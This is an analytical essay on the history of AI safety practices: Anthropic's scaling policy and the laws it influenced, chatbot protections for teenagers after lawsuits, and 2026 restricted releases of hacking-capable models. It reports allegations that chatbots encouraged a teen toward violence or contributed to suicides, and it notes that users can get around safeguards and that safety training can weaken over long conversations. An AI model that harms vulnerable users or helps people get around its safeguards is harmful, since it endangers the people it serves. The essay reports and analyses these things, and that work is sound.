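The case for crediting Anthropic is that it put the idea into practice, whether or not the idea was its own. ARC Evals had an outline but no models of its own to apply it to. Anthropic, with the formal approval of its board, showed that a company could accept a public limit on its own work and stay in business. In May 2025 it showed that the protections were also practical by putting its level 3 measures into effect, including classifiers (programs that check what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

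Anthropic also took a risk by going first. A promise to pause could have seriously hurt the company if its rivals had made no such promise, and it left Anthropic open to accusations of bad faith if it ever changed its mind. Later companies could see what the promise looked like in practice before deciding how much of it to accept.

Anthropic's working example probably sped up other companies' frameworks too, because officials find it easier to ask for something that a company already does. At Seoul, governments could point to three existing frameworks, and without Anthropic's there might have been none. If so, Anthropic deserves some credit even for the frameworks that companies published because of the Seoul commitments.

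ARC Evals' pitch and the British government's request, both under way by September 2023, could have produced much the same result without Anthropic. In its outline, ARC Evals thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. That was partly salesmanship, but the organisation was in a good position to judge. OpenAI already had a threshold for deployment, had just set up a team to work on catastrophic risks, and still had to answer the British government's request. If Anthropic had published nothing, OpenAI would quite likely have had a framework by the Seoul summit, five months later than it actually did, and DeepMind's would probably have appeared when it did.

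A delay of about five months at one company is a real but modest effect. The effect would be larger if the Seoul commitments depended on Anthropic's example, but whether they did is the hardest part to judge. The British government put capability scaling at the top of its list when only one company had a policy, and perhaps when none did, so it evidently didn't need to see several policies in operation before asking for more. The frameworks might still have been vaguer without Anthropic, because once the first company has promised to pause, it is embarrassing for the next to promise nothing.

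ARC Evals would have been harder to replace, because it influenced Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, a California bill and probably the British request, and there is no sign that anyone else was promoting a similar outline at the time. But OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board suggests that someone would eventually have adopted some kind of capability threshold, though perhaps in private.

### From promise to legal duty

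Anthropic says its policy helped bring about California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three call for large developers to have a framework for catastrophic risks. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as the first law in the United States to require openness about safety plans for the most advanced models.

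California's law requires a large developer to publish its framework, follow it, and explain how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law made frameworks mandatory but left most of their content, including the thresholds and protections, to the developer. New York's act requires much the same.

The EU code is more specific, requiring companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. This recalls Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each safety level before training a model that reached the one below it. The resemblance is only moderate evidence of borrowing, because anyone designing tiers as a warning would need one that the model had not yet reached. Unlike California's law, the code also adopted a version of the halt, under which signatories agree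 to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

Voluntary frameworks made these laws easier to pass, but the California law did not originate only with Anthropic. Wiener also wrote SB 294, which set out a similar duty six days before Anthropic published its policy. He followed it with a fuller bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then with SB 53. ARC Evals' advice reached California law through Wiener's office and would have done so without Anthropic's policy, although by 2025 he could point out that the leading companies already had such documents.

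Some companies now keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the EU require, and OpenAI says it applies relevant parts of the company's existing approach to those requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This separation may make it easier for a company to change its voluntary policy without affecting its legal commitments.

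### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It gave several reasons. Its models could pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it hoped. And the old policy implied some protections for later levels, such as security against the best-equipped states, that one company couldn't achieve alone.

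The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the level 3 protections in the first group and moves stronger security into the second. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

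Karnofsky led the rewriting. He thinks the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a costly halt while rivals carried on. ARC Evals' 2023 outline had allowed for this problem by suggesting that a company might keep going if its rivals' progress was dangerous enough, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, widened it to cover a rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

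Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but they came to see the risk reports and published goals as partly making up for that. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep, but they also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

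Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated in April, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic commits to make a significant effort to match a rival's protections if there is strong evidence that they work better and it can introduce them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise, but worry that some will instead use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If companies drop their promises to halt and cite version 3 of Anthropic's policy, that will be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the order in which companies first published frameworks, because no summit has asked them to drop those promises.

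## Chatbot protections for teenagers under legal pressure, 2024 to 2026

Protections for teenagers who use chatbots show the effect of common pressure more clearly than the British government's 2023 request for AI companies' safety policies. One of the government's advisers had designed much of what the companies then adopted, so it is hard to say what the request achieved by itself. The parents, journalists and regulators who demanded protections for teenagers mostly left the design to the companies. Between 29 September and 29 October 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI each launched or announced a major protection, and the three were quite different.

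### Lawsuits, inquiries and responses

The pressure began with Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. According to court records described in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent company on 22 October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Two Texas families sued that December. They claimed that a chatbot had suggested to one child that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

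In August 2025, much larger companies came under pressure. Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that apparently allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the guidelines' examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. State attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT extensively.

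In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, limit children's use and inform parents of the risks. The seven included both Meta and its subsidiary Instagram. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies, and they did not require any company to change its products.

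California enacted SB 243 in October. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

| Date | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI (22nd) | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and stricter filtering for minors |
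| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI (9th) | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI launches Parental Insights |
| August 2025 | Reuters report on Meta; attorneys general's letter; Raine suit against OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls (26th) |
| September 2025 | FTC orders | OpenAI announces plans for age prediction (16th) and launches parental controls (29th) |
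| October 2025 | SB 243; Senate bill on AI companions (28th) | Meta announces parental controls (17th); Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Garcia agree to settle (7th) | OpenAI begins age prediction (20th); Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters (23rd) |

Two of the responses came at almost the same time as a lawsuit. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the changes that Character.AI publicised within about a day of Garcia's suit. The company can't have built them that quickly, but it may have known about the case for months, since Garcia's son had died in February 2024. OpenAI first promised parental controls on the day news of the Raine suit broke, as Edwards (2025) notes in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they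 need it most"*. In its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. The suit, or the publicity around it, apparently brought the announcement forward.

### How the protections work

Parental Insights shows parents how much their child uses Character.AI and which characters the child talks to most. The teenager has to switch it on and enter a parent's email address, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). When Futurism reporters tested it, the parent got an email after the user turned it off. But a teenager could avoid Parental Insights by opening another account, which required little more than a second email address.

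OpenAI's controls also need the teenager's cooperation. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts. ChatGPT then applies stricter content rules to the teenager's account, and only the parent can relax them. Parents can block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of OpenAI's training data. If the teenager unlinks the account, OpenAI tells the parent.

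The system also looks for signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm. A small, trained team reviews possible cases and contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert if it finds acute distress. OpenAI expects some false alarms but thinks staying silent would be worse.

Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents never set up linked accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

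OpenAI treats a user as a minor when it is unsure. The right threshold for doing so depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a user is under 18, A the harm of restricting an adult by mistake, and T the harm of giving a teenager the adult version. The restrictions do more good than harm if pT is greater than (1 − p)A, or equivalently if p is greater than A/(A + T). If T is nine times A, OpenAI should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. If the selfie check halves the harm to adults, the threshold falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an easy appeal allows a company to be more cautious. A lower threshold also means that more adults have to send a photograph of themselves to a company they may never have heard of.

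Meta's planned controls would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics the teenagers had discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off the main AI assistant, as Ortutay (2025) reports in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. In January 2026, before the controls for AI characters were ready, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters worldwide while it built a new version.

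Character.AI went furthest, barring users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November 2025, though they could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Until then it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. It also introduced a new age-checking system. The ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

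### What existed before the lawsuits

Some protections existed before the lawsuits that supposedly caused them. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and by August 2025 it was blocking more content for users it knew to be minors. A week after news of the Raine suit, OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building features for families "earlier this year".

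If so, the suit can't have been the origin of OpenAI's parental controls. But a company that has just been sued has an obvious interest in saying it was already working on the problem, and "earlier this year" could mean January or July. Even a January start would have come after Garcia's suit and after Character.AI said it was developing its own parental controls, as Gülen (2024) reported in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*. OpenAI could have been responding to Character.AI's troubles before it was sued itself.

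OpenAI's policy on emergencies gives clearer evidence of a change under pressure. On 26 August the company wrote that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By 16 September it said it might involve law enforcement if a teenager was in acute distress and it could not reach a parent. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, said that the company now put safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers. OpenAI had reversed part of its policy in three weeks, and the FTC had issued its orders in the same period.

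### Older sources in social media and film

Very few of these protections were new. ChatGPT and Character.AI both set a minimum age of 13, probably because American privacy law has given special protection to younger children's data since 1998. Parents had been able to set time limits on phones and games consoles for years. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* mentions YouTube and Roblox, an online game platform, as services that limit time or content without keeping minors out.

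Meta has publicly named two sources for its chatbot protections for teenagers. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) write that the company applied to its chatbots a framework similar to that of Teen Accounts, its existing protections for young users. They add that film ratings for ages 13 and over inspired the rules for what its AI may tell teenagers. Meta later had to clarify that it had used the film industry's public guidelines without working with the Motion Picture Association, which had not approved the result.

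OpenAI's age prediction resembles a system at YouTube, according to Biometric Update, and Roblox and Reddit, like OpenAI, use Persona for age checks. OpenAI may well have learned from these services, but the resemblance doesn't show that it did, because any large website already has the kind of user data that age prediction relies on. Sharing a supplier is stronger evidence of a common source, but only for the selfie check.

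Character.AI launched its parental tool six months before OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) pointed out. The earlier date is only weak evidence that Character.AI influenced OpenAI, because both companies could have taken the idea from social media or games. Character.AI called its ban more conservative than its peers' measures, but Anthropic's terms already limited Claude to adults.

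### What pressure explains

Shared pressure explains the timing well. Companies with very different products acted within the same few months, soon after events that each had reason to fear. The pressure also explains why they adopted measures that had been available for years. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that a company was negligent, so the companies could add protections without greatly weakening their position in court.

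Pressure explains less about the designs. SB 243 didn't require linked accounts, age prediction or a ban, and the FTC asked only what the companies were doing. Some critics were more specific. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and cited its alleged lack of age verification. Lawyers at any chatbot company would have noticed the ruling. All three companies had some way of estimating or checking ages by January 2026, although any company with separate rules for teenagers would need one.

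The day before Character.AI announced its ban, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions. The company almost certainly took more than a day to make such a large decision, but it may have known that the bill was coming.

The companies' products account for much of the remaining difference. If OpenAI had banned teenagers, it would have lost the many students who use ChatGPT for schoolwork. Character.AI mainly offered the kind of conversation that its critics objected to. Meta had both a general assistant and a set of AI characters, and by January 2026 it had decided to let teenagers keep using the assistant but suspend their access to the characters. So both companies with AI characters excluded teenagers from them, while both with general assistants kept teenagers and restricted the content. We would expect this pattern if similar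 products under similar pressure lead to similar safeguards, but with only three companies it could easily be chance, and Meta described its exclusion as temporary.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason for predicting ages. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT when it introduced the system. It therefore needed to know which users were adults. Altman had written in September that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults", which no plaintiff had asked it to do.

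### The companies' reasons and their critics

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, Character.AI explained its ban by citing news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This explanation is believable because it was inconvenient for the company to admit that outsiders had pushed it and that better filters might not be enough. If it believed the latter, it also had a reason to prefer a ban to another filter.

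OpenAI cited the recent cases and said it had consulted experts, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure at the time, so the company had more than one reason to listen to them. Mosseri and Wang, at Meta, wrote about what parents had told the company and did not mention the Reuters report or the FTC. This omission is only weak evidence that the report and the FTC's orders had no effect, since Meta's announcement came about two months after the report and five weeks after the orders.

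Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step". She complained that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect users' privacy. She also worried about how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and pointed out that adults would still have the features that encouraged this dependence.

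### Courts and evidence by late 2026

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen. Garcia and the other families settled with Character.AI, and the courts dismissed four of the cases that month. Judge Conway had said in 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, which the constitution might protect, and the settlement left that question open. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Companies were therefore responding to a risk that nobody could estimate well, and early protections may have looked like an inexpensive way to guard against it.

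The pressure has since become more specific. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots. A company under such an order may have much less choice about its product's design than it had in 2025.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens the same month. It is the default for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders.

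There is little public evidence that any of these protections work. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from minors, but these measure the models' answers, not how often the company recognises a teenager or whether teenagers are safer. The company has admitted that users can get around its safeguards and that a model's safety training may weaken over a long conversation. The second weakness is serious because a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot is likely to have long conversations with it.

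The new protections did not stop the lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting a harmful product as safe and using children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints contain large identical passages. The states also share the same lawyers, so their suits are closer to a single judgement about ChatGPT than to eight independent ones. OpenAI must still defend itself in nine courts, including one in Florida, which sued in June.

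Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company also had trouble earning money, so its bankruptcy doesn't show that excluding teenagers is unaffordable.

The ban ended minors' open-ended chats but did not settle what would happen to the old ones. The company planned an auction for 1 December that included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, and the opening $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to protect the data. Maryland's attorney general said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts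 and deepest fears" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

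## Restricted release of models able to hack, 2026

In February and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to models that can hack, before anyone forced them to. The US government began to impose its own restrictions in June. Companies changed their chatbots for teenagers, by contrast, after outsiders had demanded it.

A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A software developer can fix a flaw the model finds, while a criminal can use it to break in, and both may type the same request. A company that restricts release hopes to give defenders this ability earlier than attackers, or in a stronger form.

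### Two designs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Ordinary customers could use the model, but it refused clearly malicious requests, and automatic classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI admitted that such protections had made honest security work harder, because a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer or an attacker. Under the new programme, users who verified their identity would face fewer refusals. According to Willison (2026), they did this by submitting a photo of a government ID to Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT. Security teams could ask to join an invitation-only tier with more capable or more permissive models.

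Anthropic announced a much more drastic restriction on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity.

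On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to help analyse software without its source code.

OpenAI took applications and checked identities, while Anthropic mostly chose its partners. Maintainers of open-source software could, however, apply to Anthropic. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It didn't name Anthropic, but the remark came a week after Project Glasswing. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so the two programmes were more alike at the top tier than the remark suggests.

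The companies also withheld different things. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples from the next generation of models. When a user asked for a working attack on a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refused by default but wrote the attack for a user with trusted access. When the user asked to run the attack on a live website, only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead, and it tried the attack on a test service. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so the public had a model with nearly the same ability but without permission to use all of it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, including the abilities that had nothing to do with hacking.

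### Who was first?

On 9 April, Axios called Anthropic the first AI company to take such an approach "with a new model". The story, now headed *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use*, also mentioned OpenAI's February programme. Axios later corrected its original claim that OpenAI would stagger the release of its next model, because OpenAI was preparing a separate cybersecurity product.

The claim that Anthropic was first depends on the words "with a new model". Without them, OpenAI was first by two months. Even with them, the claim needs a generous reading, because GPT-5.3-Codex was also new when OpenAI launched its programme, although OpenAI had not withheld it from the public.

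| If the safeguard is | the earliest known example is |
|---|---|
| Holding back a language model for fear of misuse | OpenAI's larger versions of GPT-2, February 2019 |
| Relaxing restrictions on hacking for verified defenders | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 |
| Keeping a whole new model from the public because it can hack | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Training a version of a model to refuse defenders less | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026, or whatever its invited users received from February |

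In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz claimed that Mythos was the first model since GPT-2 to start with no public release. But OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day, so Mythos had no precedent if the claim is taken strictly. If restricted access is enough, GPT-3 also counts, since people initially had to apply to use it.

Some journalists reversed the order of events. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) credits Anthropic with setting the precedent and says that OpenAI "follows a similar defensive blueprint", but the OpenAI programme it describes had started two months earlier. Willison called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but admitted that he had missed the February launch. The launch was easy to miss because a company that says its model is too dangerous to sell gets far more attention than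 one that adds an identity check.

### What each company had planned

OpenAI has the better evidence of early planning. On 10 December 2025, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would soon introduce a tiered trusted access programme for people working on cyber defence. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing almost four months later, so OpenAI can't have copied the basic idea from that announcement.

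According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, and the company decided on a limited release after seeing what it could do to operating systems and browsers. By 26 March, Anthropic had put the plan in a draft announcement, which it accidentally left where anyone could find it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the draft proposed early access for organisations that could use the model to strengthen their software. By 7 April, several partners had been using the model for weeks.

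The leaked draft is unusually good evidence of motive because Anthropic had not yet chosen to publish it, and it gives the same main reason as the final announcement. However, OpenAI had promised and launched its programme before this planning took place, so the programme could have influenced Anthropic, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

GPT-5.4-Cyber is harder to date. Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a product two days after Project Glasswing, which is very little time to train a model, test it and choose partners. The leak came 19 days before OpenAI's launch, so it may have sped up the work. But OpenAI had offered "more cyber capable or permissive models" to invited users in February, so the idea of a special version was older than the leak.

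### Why both companies acted

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became good at hacking at about the same time. On capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into systems, OpenAI's score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. In the same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in working software.

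This explains the timing better than it explains the safeguard. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 on general sale, and in April its own verification programme for security professionals was still "upcoming". So two companies offering models with similar abilities in the same week responded differently. According to the system card, Anthropic's frontier safety framework did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview, so someone at Anthropic had to decide that this model was different.

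Rivalry probably affected how OpenAI presented its April expansion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) raises the possibility of "Anthropic envy", though it puts more weight on the new habit of releasing dangerous models cautiously. Rivalry can't explain the programme itself, which OpenAI had announced in December. Both companies also had a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* points out that selective access let them sell their most powerful models while keeping those models from criminals, and that security firms were lobbying for access.

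Both companies could also have drawn on a published proposal. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed "differential access", meaning that developers should shape who gets AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. According to a summary by IAPS, the institute where several of them worked, developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, but control the distribution of riskier ones and serve certain defenders first.

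A year later Ee and Kraprayoon, who had helped write the proposal, pointed out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) how closely Project Glasswing resembled it. They recalled suggesting "small, trusted coalitions" between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became Glasswing partners.

The value of that match depends on how many organisations were obvious candidates. If Anthropic had picked its 11 partners at random from N candidates, the chance of including all three would be

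(11 × 10 × 9) / (N(N − 1)(N − 2)).

With 30 candidates this is about 4%, which would be fairly strong evidence of a link. With 15 it is 36%, which would be weak evidence. Few organisations matter as much to the world's software as these three, so 15 seems closer to the truth. The words "such as" also leave open whether the proposal named others that did not become partners. Neither company used the term "differential access" when it launched its programme. The proposal may well have helped, since people at both companies work on this subject, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did.

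An older shared source is responsible disclosure, the security industry's custom that OpenAI had cited for GPT-2. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told Axios that the argument over staggered releases was the same one his field had been having for decades. The custom fits Mythos much better than it fitted GPT-2, because this time there was something to repair. Anthropic followed it directly for individual flaws. For those that nobody had yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing now but can later prove what the company knew on that date. (Historians of AI safeguards would have an easier job if laboratories did the same with their draft policies.)

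If a model keeps finding new flaws, there is no obvious date for ending the delay. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards. By that estimate, its own restraint could protect people for roughly that long at most.

### Was the restriction necessary?

The most detailed objection came from Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm AISLE. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models that OpenAI had released openly in August 2025. The larger one also worked out the core of a much subtler flaw that had gone undetected in OpenBSD for 27 years.

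A reader then asked whether the models could tell when a flaw had been fixed. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they still reported a flaw. Reporting a flaw is weak evidence of a model's skill if the model also reports flaws in safe code. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right every time.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that Fort's models had received detailed context and hints about where to look, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that open models could find a flaw and build an attack on their own. He also has a business interest in the conclusion that a good system matters more than a particular model, although AISLE had itself found well over a hundred flaws by then.

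Fort's results weaken some reasons for the restriction more than others. He told Axios that holding back a model makes more sense if the worry is its ability to write attacks rather than to find bugs. If cheap models can already do much of the bug-finding, withholding a better model does little to hinder a determined attacker and may slow down defenders without access. Mythos Preview seemed furthest ahead at writing attacks, which is a better argument for Anthropic's decision.

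Others suspected that Anthropic did not have enough computers to offer the model to everyone. The leaked draft gives them some support, since it described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it must become more efficient before any general release (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). Dave Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) noted that the suspicion had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable, and that the company maintained its motive was purely safety. In a statement about adding more partners, Anthropic also told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

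The draft makes it hard to believe that danger was the only reason for restricting the release, but limited capacity can't be the whole explanation either. A company that is merely short of computers can raise its price or limit each customer's use. It doesn't need to choose people who maintain operating systems and forbid them to use the model for anything but security. Most likely, cost and danger were both reasons not to release the model generally, and danger determined who got access.

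### From advice to compulsion

The White House weighed in on Anthropic's list of partners before it had a formal process for doing so. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the government, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

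President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would make American companies less competitive. The order told federal agencies to work out which models count as frontier models and to design a voluntary framework for examining them. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and that agencies could help select those partners. The order therefore assumed that developers would release models to a chosen group first, as OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing. It also ruled out any mandatory licence or preclearance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

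On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 to the public. Both used the same new underlying model, but Fable 5 passed risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately cautious and that some legitimate requests would also go to the older model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

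Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that on 22 June OpenAI was still widening access, through a programme that let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products. Four days later, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and that this kind of government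 process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic said the government had let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, although Anthropic had designed it as the safer version. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, without any law or oversight.

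Both Anthropic models were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But the government kept its influence over the lists. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both companies' partner programmes now needed government approval. The White House still called participation voluntary, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. However, the export order against Anthropic's two models had given its rival good reason to take part.

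### Credit after June

The administration deserves the credit or blame for limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved. OpenAI's objection to the limit makes this more believable, since a company that wanted to look responsible could have presented the limit as its own idea. But OpenAI also said that uncertainty about the model justified a phased release, so it might have staged the release anyway, perhaps to more customers.

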